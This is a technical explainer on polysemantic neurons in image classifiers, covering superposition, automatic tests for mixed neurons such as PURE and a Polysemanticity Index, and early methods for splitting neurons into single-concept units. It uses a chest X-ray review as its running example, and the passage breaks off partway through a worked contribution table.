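# Splitting polysemantic neurons in vision models into single-concept units, and what this does for safety-critical use

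## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds strongly to two or more unrelated things, such as the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Networks that classify images often contain such neurons. They make it harder to understand how a network arrived at an answer, because any of those things in the picture could have caused a strong response. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to split polysemantic neurons into monosemantic units, which respond to only one concept, meaning a visual pattern that a person can recognise and name, such as fur or a clock face.

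This work is part of mechanistic interpretability. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They name law and medicine as areas where validating an AI system's decisions is especially important.

### Layers, neurons and channels

A vision network takes in an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's outputs. A neuron is one output of a layer, and its activation is the value of that output for a given input. To compute it, the network multiplies each incoming value by a weight and adds up the products. Many networks then replace a negative sum with zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). For example, suppose a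 neuron has a weight of 2 on a wheel detector and a weight of −1 on a fur detector. If the wheel detector outputs 3 and the fur detector outputs 0, the neuron outputs 6. If the wheel detector outputs 0 and the fur detector outputs 3, the sum is −3, so the neuron outputs 0. Training adjusts the network's millions of weights until its final outputs match the desired ones.

A convolutional network applies each of its small grids of weights at every position of the image. Each grid acts as a detector called a channel, and in these networks "neuron" and "channel" mean the same thing. A channel produces a map of activations, so researchers who want one number per image usually take the map's maximum or average.

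The best-studied example is InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google researchers introduced in 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined its individual neurons and found detectors for edges and curves in the early layers and for things like floppy ears and wheels in later ones. The weights between these neurons were often understandable too. For example, a car detector in one of the middle layers takes input from wheel detectors at the bottom of its field of view and window detectors at the top. The units and connections that compute a given feature are called a circuit.

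Other names recur in this research. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and the commonly used version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2015, with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and use attention to let each patch draw information from the others. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, joins an image network to a text network, trained together on captioned images so that a picture and its caption end up with similar lists of numbers. DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers that Meta released in 2023, trained on images without labels or captions.

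### Reading a neuron from pictures

Researchers usually find out what a neuron stands for by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. They run a whole dataset through the network, record the neuron's activation on each image and sort the images by it. The top few are the neuron's maximally activating images. In a convolutional network, researchers may crop each one to the patch where the channel's activation peaked. If they all show dog heads, researchers label the neuron "dog head".

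Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the neuron's activation. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, so Olah and colleagues treat the image as evidence of what causes the neuron to fire. Dataset images show how the neuron behaves on ordinary photographs and whether a second kind of stimulus also activates it, which the synthetic image cannot show. For their curve detectors, they also drew artificial curves at different angles, rotated photographs until one detector stopped responding and its neighbour took over, and set a group of weights by hand that closely mimicked the trained ones. They still do not rule out that some rare other stimulus activates the detectors.

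Most neurons are never studied that closely, and a handful of top images is weak evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on a language model. The top examples for randomly chosen combinations of neurons showed coherent patterns about as often as those for individual neurons. A person may therefore correctly see a theme in a neuron's top nine images and still be wrong about what the neuron responds to.

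### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues conclude that it isn't detecting a subtle feature common to all three, such as a curve or gloss, because feature visualisation produced separate images of a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a blend. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, describes a way to test for a shared feature. If the neuron tracked sleekness, the images that excite it should also include snakes and ferrets, but for neurons of this kind they do not.

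The test can only rule out shared properties that someone thinks of, so whether a neuron counts as "polysemantic" always depends on the concepts people have. This is a small concern for a neuron that responds to cats and cars, but it could be a larger one in a network that reads tissue samples, because a pathologist may see signs of one disease in two patterns that look unrelated to an engineer.

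Variety by itself does not make a neuron polysemantic either. InceptionV1 has separate detectors for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and a later neuron that responds to both. Two kinds of image activate that neuron most strongly, but both show the same concept, so researchers call it multifaceted. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, whose supplement already contained an example with unrelated features. A year later, the article *Feature Visualization* made the cat-and-car neuron well known and concluded from it that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

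Polysemantic neurons cause the most difficulty when researchers try to follow a computation from layer to layer. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be considered individually. The weight might be large because wheels help to detect cars or because fur helps to detect cats, and researchers can't tell which from its value.

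### Superposition

The leading explanation for why training produces such neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say they are not sure of any definition, but work with the idea that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own. Directions here are geometric. The activations of a layer with two neurons are a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. A feature that raises neuron 1 by 1 and neuron 2 by 0.5 moves that point in the direction (1, 0.5).

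*Zoom In* describes a neuron in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 that cleanly detects cars. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so difficulty telling them apart is probably not why it mixed them again. Olah and colleagues suggest that mixing them saves neurons. It does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, because later layers can still recover the dog feature.

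A small example shows how the saving works and what it costs. Let a layer have two neurons and let it store three features, say cat, car and clock, along directions 120 degrees apart:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- clock: (−0.5, −0.87)

Neuron 1 goes up by 1 for a cat and down by 0.5 for a car or a clock. Neuron 2 goes up by 0.87 for a car and down by the same amount for a clock. So each neuron responds to more than one feature. The values can be negative because this toy layer has no ReLU of its own. Rotating all three feature directions by 30 degrees makes neuron 2 go up by 0.5 for either a cat or a car, much like the neuron in InceptionV1.

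Reading a feature back means multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative sum with zero. Elhage and colleagues use this method in their experiments, but add an adjustable constant to the sum before replacing negatives. With a cat alone in the picture, the activations are (1, 0). The sums are 1 for cat and −0.5 for both car and clock. Replacing the negatives with zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. With a cat and a car together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). The result for cat is now 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.5, and the result for car is −0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, which also rounds to 0.5.

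| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reads | Car reads | Clock reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cat, car and clock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each feature that is present lowers the reading of every other feature by half its own strength, an effect called interference. A faint feature beside a strong one can therefore read as zero. With a cat at strength 1 and a car at strength 0.4, the car's reading is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the cut turns into zero. The last row of the table shows a worse case, a picture with all three features. Shi and colleagues, who work through the same geometry, note that this picture produces the same activations as an empty one, so no method of reading the activations can tell the two apart.

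Whether sharing neurons reduces error depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three features is present in 5% of images, independently of the others. Two or more occur together in about 0.7% of images, and the squared error of the read-back, summed over the three features, averages about 0.004. If one neuron were used only for cats and the other only for cars, with clocks always treated as absent, the average error would be 0.05, more than twelve times as much. If each feature were present in half of all images, the shared arrangement would have a slightly higher average error than the separate one, 0.56 compared with 0.50.

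Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon. A version that did not set negative outputs to zero stored only as many features as it had dimensions.

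Real layers, with hundreds or thousands of neurons, have room for far more features. A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*, and features along these directions interfere only a little. But the experiments used synthetic data and tiny networks, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

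*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. But in medicine a sign can be both rare and critical. If the toy results do carry over, a sign of an uncommon disease may well share neurons with something unrelated unless the developers deliberately weight it heavily, because training responds to how often a feature occurs and how much the average error rises without it.

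### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity means that a neuron responds to several unrelated things, and superposition is one hypothesis about why. Neurons can be polysemantic even when a layer has enough of them to represent each feature separately.

A neuron can respond to unrelated things when features do not line up with the neuron axes. Suppose two neurons store two features, cat along (0.71, 0.71) and car along (−0.71, 0.71). Neuron 2 responds equally to both, so its top images would show cats and cars. The directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere. With both present, the activations are (0, 1.41) and each feature reads back as 1, compared with 0.5 in the three-feature layer. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition that requires the directions themselves to overlap, so by their definition this layer is not in superposition. Olah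 (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, sets the case aside as trivial because rotating a set of directions leaves its geometry unchanged, but it is not trivial for someone who can examine only the neurons.

ReLU somewhat discourages such rotations during training because it acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. Some layers have no privileged basis, such as the running total to which each transformer block adds its output, so there is no reason to expect their individual coordinates to mean anything.

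Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance, even when there are enough of them for every feature, as Lecomte and colleagues (2024) show with theory and experiments in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. Training starts from random weights, so one neuron may happen to begin as the best match for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens the overlap. They call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to several sources, including noise in the neurons and regularisation, which adds terms to the training objective that, for example, favour sparse activity. These overlaps can be common at the start. If each of 256 features begins closest to a random one of 1,024 neurons, about 32 pairs of features will begin on the same neuron, although at least three quarters of the neurons are free. How many of these pairs survive depends on the training. Probably few last if the two features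 often occur together, because confusing them then increases the training error.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists a related hypothesis that noise during training, such as dropout (randomly switching off neurons), leads to redundant representations. Shi and colleagues note that no one has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained network. Even a long list of polysemantic neurons therefore does not prove superposition.

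How polysemantic neurons can be separated depends on why they are polysemantic. If the features are only rotated relative to the neurons, a new set of axes, as many as there are neurons, separates them without loss. Under superposition, full separation needs more units than the layer has neurons, so standard statistical methods such as principal component analysis, which return at most one direction per neuron, are not enough. Incidental polysemanticity might in principle disappear if the model were retrained from another random start or with a different objective. Most methods for splitting neurons provide extra units without first identifying the cause.

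### What a safety reviewer wants from a unit

A reviewer might have to decide whether a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays is fit for use in a hospital. One of the network's neurons might respond to a hazy shadow in the lung and, separately, to the lettering that one clinic's equipment prints in the corner of the film.

The reviewer first wants to name the neuron. "Hazy shadow" fits some of its top images and "lettering" fits the others, but a label that joins the two describes no medical finding. She also wants to predict when the neuron will fire on new films, because a name that doesn't let her do this describes only the images she has already seen. With a mixed neuron, she can correctly predict its response to every shadow and still not expect it to fire on a healthy patient's film from the clinic that uses the lettering.

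The reviewer also wants to trace the unit's part in the decision, which means knowing what activated the unit for this patient and how much it added to the answer "pneumonia". A mixed neuron's contribution is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because the same amount could have come from the lung or from the corner of the film.

Finally, she wants to find out whether the network relies on the wrong cue. If the clinic with the lettering treats sicker patients, the network may have learned to associate lettering with pneumonia, and it will then fail elsewhere. She could check by switching the neuron off and seeing whether the answers change. But this neuron responds to both the lettering and the shadow, so a drop in accuracy would not show which of them the network had relied on. Deleting the neuron to stop the network from using the lettering would also remove a valid cue, the shadow.

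Separate units for shadow and lettering would help with all of this if they describe the network the hospital will run. Faithfulness is how closely a decomposition preserves the original network's activations and outputs. A single-concept unit from an unfaithful decomposition could mislead the reviewer more than a polysemantic neuron would, because she would have less reason to doubt it.

In 2020 Olah and colleagues hoped that it might become possible to "unfold" a network so that its polysemantic neurons turn into pure features. Researchers have since tried three main approaches. One leaves the network unchanged and divides a neuron into virtual neurons for analysis, by sorting the inputs that excite it according to the circuits that drive it. Another rewires the network to replace the neuron with several subunits that have their own weights. The third works on a whole layer rather than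 on single neurons. It trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites the layer's activations as a combination of a few out of many learned SAE features, each with its own direction.

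## Deciding whether a neuron is polysemantic

Before splitting a neuron, researchers need to know whether it responds to more than one thing. People found the cat-and-car neuron by looking at the images that activated it most strongly, but the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 alone has 2,048 channels. Checking them all by hand would take days, and the verdicts would depend on who was looking. Automatic tests therefore use a second network to measure how similar a neuron's top images are. Most use CLIP, which turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, with similar embeddings for images of similar content. If the embeddings of a neuron's top images fall into two separate groups, the neuron may well respond to two different things.

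### Distances between the top images

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version of this test to find neurons worth splitting. For each neuron in the penultimate layer of a ResNet, it takes the 100 ImageNet test images that activate the neuron most. It crops each image to the part that drove the activation, to remove scenery unrelated to the neuron. CLIP then embeds the crops, and k-means sorts them into two groups. K-means starts with two provisional centres, assigns each crop to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its crops, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

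The score is the average distance between crops in different groups minus the average distance between crops in the same group. Suppose a neuron's crops show dog faces and printed letters, and the average distance is 10 between the groups and 6 within them, giving a score of 4. If all the crops showed dog faces, k-means would still split them into two groups, but the distances might be 6.5 and 6, giving a score of 0.5.

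Splitting the crops made the groups more uniform for most of ResNet-50's neurons, which is expected because the algorithm always returns two groups. Dreyer and colleagues saw a larger improvement for "a few hundred of the 2048 neurons" and took this as a sign of polysemanticity. One such neuron responded to dog faces and to text or horizontal lines. If "a few hundred" means 200 to 400, these neurons make up 10% to 20% of the layer. This is only a rough estimate because the count was read from a scatter plot without a fixed cut-off.

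The 15% estimate may also be too low. Neuron 1177 seems to respond to three things, so dividing its images into two groups left each group almost as varied as the whole set, and the neuron scored poorly. Dreyer and colleagues also showed five randomly chosen neurons and judged three of them polysemantic. If 15% of the layer were polysemantic, a random five would include three or more only about 3% of the time. Either the draw was unusual or the distance score detects only the clearest cases.

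The proportion of monosemantic neurons may change with the size of the network. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond alike in independently trained models, including vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. These shared neurons became more selective and more often monosemantic as the models grew, while the rest stayed less selective. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones. Larger models may therefore contain more monosemantic neurons but a smaller proportion of them.

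Later work kept the two clusters but changed the formula. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores a neuron by how different the two clusters' combined embeddings are, and *DUNE* (2026) adapts that score to units in DINOv2.

### The Polysemanticity Index

A difference in distance has no natural zero, and it does not show whether the groups are meaningful. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to fix both problems with a score that combines three kinds of evidence. They computed it for the channels of layer3 and layer4, the last two of ResNet-50's four main stages. They used Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, and enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels.

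For each channel, the 50 image patches with the highest activations are collected and embedded with CLIP. K-means then divides the patches into two, three, four and five clusters in turn, and the number that separates them best is kept. Most of the high-scoring channels in layer4 ended up with two or three clusters.

The first factor, geometric separation, is the average silhouette coefficient of the patches. For one patch, let *a* be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and *b* its average distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster. The patch's coefficient is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. A patch with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8 gets 0.75, while a patch halfway between two clusters gets 0.

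Gupta and Kumar next check whether the clusters agree with class labels. They use normalised mutual information, which measures how well a patch's cluster predicts the class of its source image, and vice versa. The value is 1 if one cluster holds 25 goldfish patches and the other holds 25 school bus patches, and 0 if both clusters contain the same mixture of the two.

The last factor measures whether the clusters have clear names beyond the class labels. Gupta and Kumar average the embeddings in each cluster and compare the result with 1,602 text prompts, which are six phrasings each of the 200 class names and 67 general concepts. A cluster's score is how much better its best prompt matches than its second-best, and the channel's score is the average across clusters. They call this "open-vocabulary distinctness", but the formula never compares one cluster with another. Two clusters that both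 match "dog" best could score as highly as one that matches "dog" and one that matches "car". A clear cluster could also score low, because its two best prompts may be the same concept in different words.

These raw scores are on different scales, and all can be above zero by chance. K-means finds some separation in any 50 points, especially when the best of four attempts is kept. Gupta and Kumar therefore recompute each score on 20 randomised versions of the data to get a null distribution, the range of scores expected without real structure. They shuffle the cluster assignments for the class-label score, use text from an unrelated domain or shuffle the text embeddings for the name score, and rotate all the embeddings together by a random amount for the separation score. They then measure how many standard deviations the actual score is above the null average and convert this to a value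 between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance.

The index is the product of the three calibrated factors. Multiplying them is meant to give high scores only to channels that do well on all three, since clusters that differ only in lighting, for example, might separate well but match no class or name. A channel at chance on every factor scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and one that is two standard deviations above chance on every factor scores about 0.68. The product is more lenient than a logical AND, to which Gupta and Kumar compare it. A channel with two nearly perfect factors and the third at chance still scores about 0.5, four times the score of a channel at chance on all three.

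The calibration of the separation factor has a more serious problem, because the randomised versions are rotations of the original points. Rotation doesn't change the distances between points, and the silhouette depends only on those distances. The randomised versions therefore have the same clusters as the original, and the calibrated factor should be close to 0.5 for every channel, apart from small differences between runs of k-means. A suitable null would draw 50 points from a single cloud with the same overall spread.

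The selection of patches could also create clusters. As the formula is written, the 50 highest activations can include several neighbouring positions in one image. Their patches would overlap, lie close together in CLIP's embedding space and share a class label, which would raise both the separation and the label agreement. Shuffling the cluster assignments does not correct for this.

### Scores and patch swaps

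Gupta and Kumar tested the index by checking how well it separates real channels from randomised data. The table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real channel scores higher than a randomly chosen null one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Score | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | 0.940 | 0.987 |
| Geometric separation only | 0.960 | 1.000 |
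| Class-label agreement only | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| Name distinctness only | 0.820 | 0.874 |

The paper's main text gives 0.599 for the full index in layer4, but the introduction matches the table, so the 0.599 is probably a mistake. The perfect score for geometric separation is harder to explain, because the rotations should have made real and null channels nearly indistinguishable. Gupta and Kumar write that the rotations destroy the geometric structure, but they also note that rotations preserve distances.

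Even with a sound null, these figures would show only that a channel's top patches have more structure than random data. A channel that responds to several breeds of dog would also pass. Showing that the index finds polysemantic neurons would require a set of channels that people had already labelled as polysemantic or monosemantic.

The median channel in layer4 scored higher on the index than three quarters of the channels in layer3, which is shallower. This fits Elhage and colleagues' observation that the fraction of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth. But two of the index's factors rely on class names or other labels, which suit deeper layers better. The top channels in layer3 responded to textures like fur, stripes and latticework, which occur across many classes, while those in layer4 responded to dog faces and car wheels. A channel that mixed two textures could therefore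 score lower than an equally polysemantic channel that mixed two objects.

The rankings were also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches per channel instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of about 0.42 with the original, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With 10 patches, the correlation was 0.21. When they replaced CLIP's text encoder with another, the name scores of 200 neurons had a correlation of 0.21 with the original scores. A researcher who used the index to pick the most polysemantic channels would therefore probably get quite a different list after a small change in the settings, although Gupta and Kumar describe the rankings as robust to reasonable changes.

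To find out whether the clusters really drive the channels, Gupta and Kumar edited images for ten high-scoring channels in layer4. In each image, they replaced the patch where the channel's activation peaked and measured the change at that spot. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's usual range. They compared this with four controls:

- a patch from the channel's other cluster, which lowered the activation
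- a patch from an unrelated neuron, which also lowered it
- a patch from the same cluster, placed elsewhere in the image, which left the activation at the original spot almost unchanged
- a change to a different region of the image, which produced no comparable increase

The differences between the same-cluster patches and the controls were statistically significant, which shows that a patch's content affects the channel's response. But the result for the other cluster is a problem for the claim that these channels are polysemantic. Both clusters come from the patches that activate the channel most, so if it responds to either concept, a patch from either cluster should keep it active. Perhaps a patch of foliage fails to do so when pasted into a scene with columns because the channel also responds to the surroundings. Placing patches from both clusters on the same plain background would test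 this. It would also help to repeat the swaps on low-scoring channels, since all ten channels had high scores.

### Windmills, dog breeds and grocery stores

Some neurons are difficult to classify even with a perfect clustering algorithm, because it isn't clear which images should count as unrelated. For example, the top images for neuron 271 in ResNet-50 include toy windmills and dogs, which CLIP puts in separate groups. Dreyer and colleagues think the neuron responds to triangular shapes, which occur in the windmills' blades and the dogs' ears. If so, it detects one thing and the CLIP test splits it wrongly. They report a similar problem with neuron 1032, which seems to detect lines spreading out from a centre, while CLIP groups its images by the objects in them.

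CLIP learned from captions, which mention dogs and windmills more often than triangles. A CLIP-based test therefore judges whether images are related roughly as a person naming the objects in them would. The network being tested may group images differently. Dreyer and colleagues found that, for abstract concepts, two images that CLIP places far apart can activate a neuron through much the same lower-level units. They ask whether images should be separated by how they look or by the difference "as seen by the model". *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score for SAE features that uses neither concept labels nor outside embedding models.

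Some early neurons of InceptionV1 also puzzled Olah and colleagues at first. The neurons turned out to respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse ones on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Someone who had sorted the neurons' top images only by object could easily have missed this.

A strict rule based on the network's own pathways can split a neuron that most people would say detects one thing. For example, InceptionV1's neuron for dog heads facing either way draws on two pathways, so the rule would split it.

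A neuron that recognises a single varied category can also respond to images that look very different. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied such neurons in a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. For each class, they grouped all the training images, about 1,300, into ten clusters by their activations in a late layer. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started feature visualisation from the blurred result instead of random noise. The visualisations of the "grocery store" neuron showed rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and the front of a shop seen from the car park. Those of the "movie theater" neuron showed rows of seats and a façade at night.

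These output neurons are useful test cases because each was trained to recognise a single class. In that sense they are monosemantic, however different their images look. A clustering test would probably still separate the shopfronts from the vegetables. The network itself sometimes distinguished the facets, classifying some of the images made for "grocery store" more confidently as "custard apple" or "fig".

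Neurons in hidden layers have no assigned class that would show whether they are polysemantic. One neuron in a late hidden layer, for example, responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might detect "something underwater", or that it might respond to several distinct concepts that other neurons help to tell apart. They tried two further methods of tracing which parts of an image activated the neuron, but neither showed which explanation was right.

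A neuron that fires for several dog breeds is polysemantic if each breed counts as a separate concept, but not if "dog" counts as a single concept. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for dog breeds, so a definition based on its classes would make such a neuron polysemantic. The label factor in the Polysemanticity Index also raises the score when clusters match different breeds.

One way to choose between such descriptions is to test which one predicts the neuron's behaviour on new images. If neuron 271 detects triangles, it should also respond to a gable roof or a paper hat, whereas if it detects dogs and windmills separately, it should respond to a dog even if its ears droop. Similarly, "dog" is a good name for the neuron that fires for several breeds only if it also fires for breeds not among its top images. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) turns this test into a score for sparse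 autoencoders. The evaluators first choose how fine the concepts should be. A judge then uses the explanation to predict the unit's behaviour on images or texts not used to write it, and the score is the improvement over an uninformative guess. The score doesn't determine which level of detail is right, but it penalises names that are too broad or too narrow to predict what the unit does.

### What the strongest activations leave out

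Both the CLIP-distance test and the Polysemanticity Index examine only a neuron's 50 or 100 strongest responses. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from such responses. They switched off each channel of ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how the accuracy and the error changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On average, the 100 images that activated a channel most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, or 2.0% in layer4. Even the top 10% of images accounted for only 31%. A strongly activating image has more effect than an average one, but the remaining images are so numerous that together they account for most of the total.

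A neuron's weaker responses can involve a different concept from its strongest ones. In layer4, neuron 136 responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, but at lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals. Someone who tested only the top 100 images could easily conclude that it detects only snow scenes. The two concepts may not be completely unrelated, since sled dogs work in snow. Neuron 140 responds to birds at all activation levels, although the kind of bird varies with the level.

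*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a method for naming neurons automatically, reports the same problem even for the most interpretable neurons it examined. The names fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images sampled from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different concepts. According to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the field, even a neuron's top nine images may show only one of several kinds of feature that it responds to strongly.

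Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, with weights chosen to predict its activation on all images. For neuron 136, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. In ResNet-50, the predictions of their best version had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, about twice that of the best earlier method they tested. But most of what these neurons do was still unexplained. Replacing the real activations in the network with the predicted ones caused an error only about 7% smaller than replacing them with the neuron's average activation.

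Including weaker activations makes it harder to separate monosemantic from polysemantic neurons. Superposition alone would give a neuron small responses to many features through interference, so a test that counted every response would find almost no monosemantic neurons. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* checks whether an explanation can correctly rank examples with low, medium and high activations, and does not set a cut-off. For the reviewer of the pneumonia network, the size of a response matters less than its effect on the diagnosis. If the clinic's lettering raises the neuron's activation only moderately, films with the lettering may never appear among the top 100, but it could still change the diagnosis for a patient close to the threshold.

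## PURE: virtual neurons from clustered circuits

The simplest way to split a neuron that looks polysemantic is to sort its top images into groups and treat each group as a separate unit. The result depends on how the method measures similarity between images. An early method compared the activations of the whole layer. PURE, which followed a year later, compares only the inputs that drove that neuron.

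### Concept vectors

The early method appeared in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* by O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023). They applied it to a layer near the end of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, and used 130 ImageNet images from each class. The layer has 2,048 channels, so averaging each channel's map over all positions gives a list of 2,048 numbers per image. The method has four steps:

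1. Take the 100 images that activate the chosen neuron most.
2. Measure the distance between the lists for every two images. Starting with each image as its own group, keep merging the closest groups until those that remain are farther apart than a threshold. This gives the number of groups.
3. Run k-means with that number, remove outliers, and drop any group with fewer than five images.
4. Average the lists in each group and scale the average to length 1. This is the group's concept vector, a direction in the layer's activation space.

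Neuron 35, for example, responds to apples and to sports scenes, and three of its top images show net-like patterns. With a threshold of 15, the second step found three groups. The third step removed the group of nets because it was too small, so the method returned two concept vectors. Only 52 of the 100 images remained in the two groups, so the vectors describe about half of the neuron's strongest responses. Other neurons responded to equally odd combinations, such as peacocks and vans (neuron 5) or toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog (neuron 27). Neuron 16, which responds to many kinds of elliptical object, gave a single vector.

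The user chooses the threshold. Neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes, and the method separates scuba divers from general scenes such as coral at thresholds between about 14 and 17, but keeps them together above 17. O'Mahony and colleagues see this as a useful way to control how fine the concepts are. They also report that most of the neurons they analysed in this layer were polysemantic to some degree, but that finding also depends partly on the threshold.

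A concept vector is a direction, so feature visualisation works on it much as it does on a neuron. The procedure adjusts the image to move the layer's activations along the vector, rather than to raise one neuron's activation. The image for neuron 35 itself was not recognisable. The image for one of its concept vectors had round shapes with a hollow like the one around an apple's stem, and the image for the other had large green areas like football pitches.

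Eight people, three of them experts in the field, then looked at the photographs that lay furthest along various concept vectors. In four questions they had to find the image that belonged to a different vector, and they always succeeded. In four others they judged whether a given label fitted a set of images, and they said it did in 31 of 32 answers (97%). The one dissenter preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". The images for each vector therefore had a theme that people could see. But O'Mahony and colleagues give no comparable score for the original neurons, so the test doesn't measure how much the splitting helped.

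PURE also reports that the images in a group had much larger projections on the concept vector than on the neuron's own axis, where a projection is how far an image's list of numbers extends in a given direction. This result follows from the method, because the fourth step chooses the direction of the group's average, and no other direction can have a higher average projection for that group.

A more serious limitation is that the vector describes the whole layer. The apple vector has a large entry for every neuron that tends to be active on the apple photographs, including any that respond to leaves or bowls. An image can therefore lie far along the vector even if neuron 35 hardly responds to it. The vector helps find more pictures like those in the group, but it does not show how much of neuron 35's activation came from an apple.

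### Following the circuit one layer back

Dreyer and colleagues based PURE on the assumption that each single-concept feature has its own circuit. A polysemantic neuron would then be a point that several circuits share. If they are right, a dog and a maze that activate the same neuron equally strongly will do so through different neurons in the layers below. Sorting the images by which lower neurons were responsible should then separate the dogs from the mazes.

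A full circuit would lead all the way back to the pixels. For simplicity, PURE follows it back by one layer only. It calculates how much each lower neuron added to the activation of the neuron under study, and the list of these amounts for one image is called a contribution vector. The idea comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a neuron's activation among its inputs in proportion to what each added to the sum. PURE uses a simple version of it:

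contribution of lower neuron *i* = *a*ᵢ × ∂*a*ₖ/∂*a*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of the lower neuron and *a*ₖ is the activation of the neuron under study. The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which *a*ₖ changes with *a*ᵢ. For an active neuron that adds up its weighted inputs, the gradient is the weight, so the contribution is the input multiplied by the weight. The contributions add up to the neuron's activation, apart from any constant the neuron adds.

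Neuron 2 in one of the networks that Dreyer and colleagues examined responds to hairy dogs and to mazes. A simplified version of such a neuron, with invented numbers, might have five inputs:

| Input | Weight | Dog image: input | Dog image: contribution | Maze image: input | Maze image: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Snout | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor lines | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
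| Right angles | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron's activation | | | 6 | | 6 |

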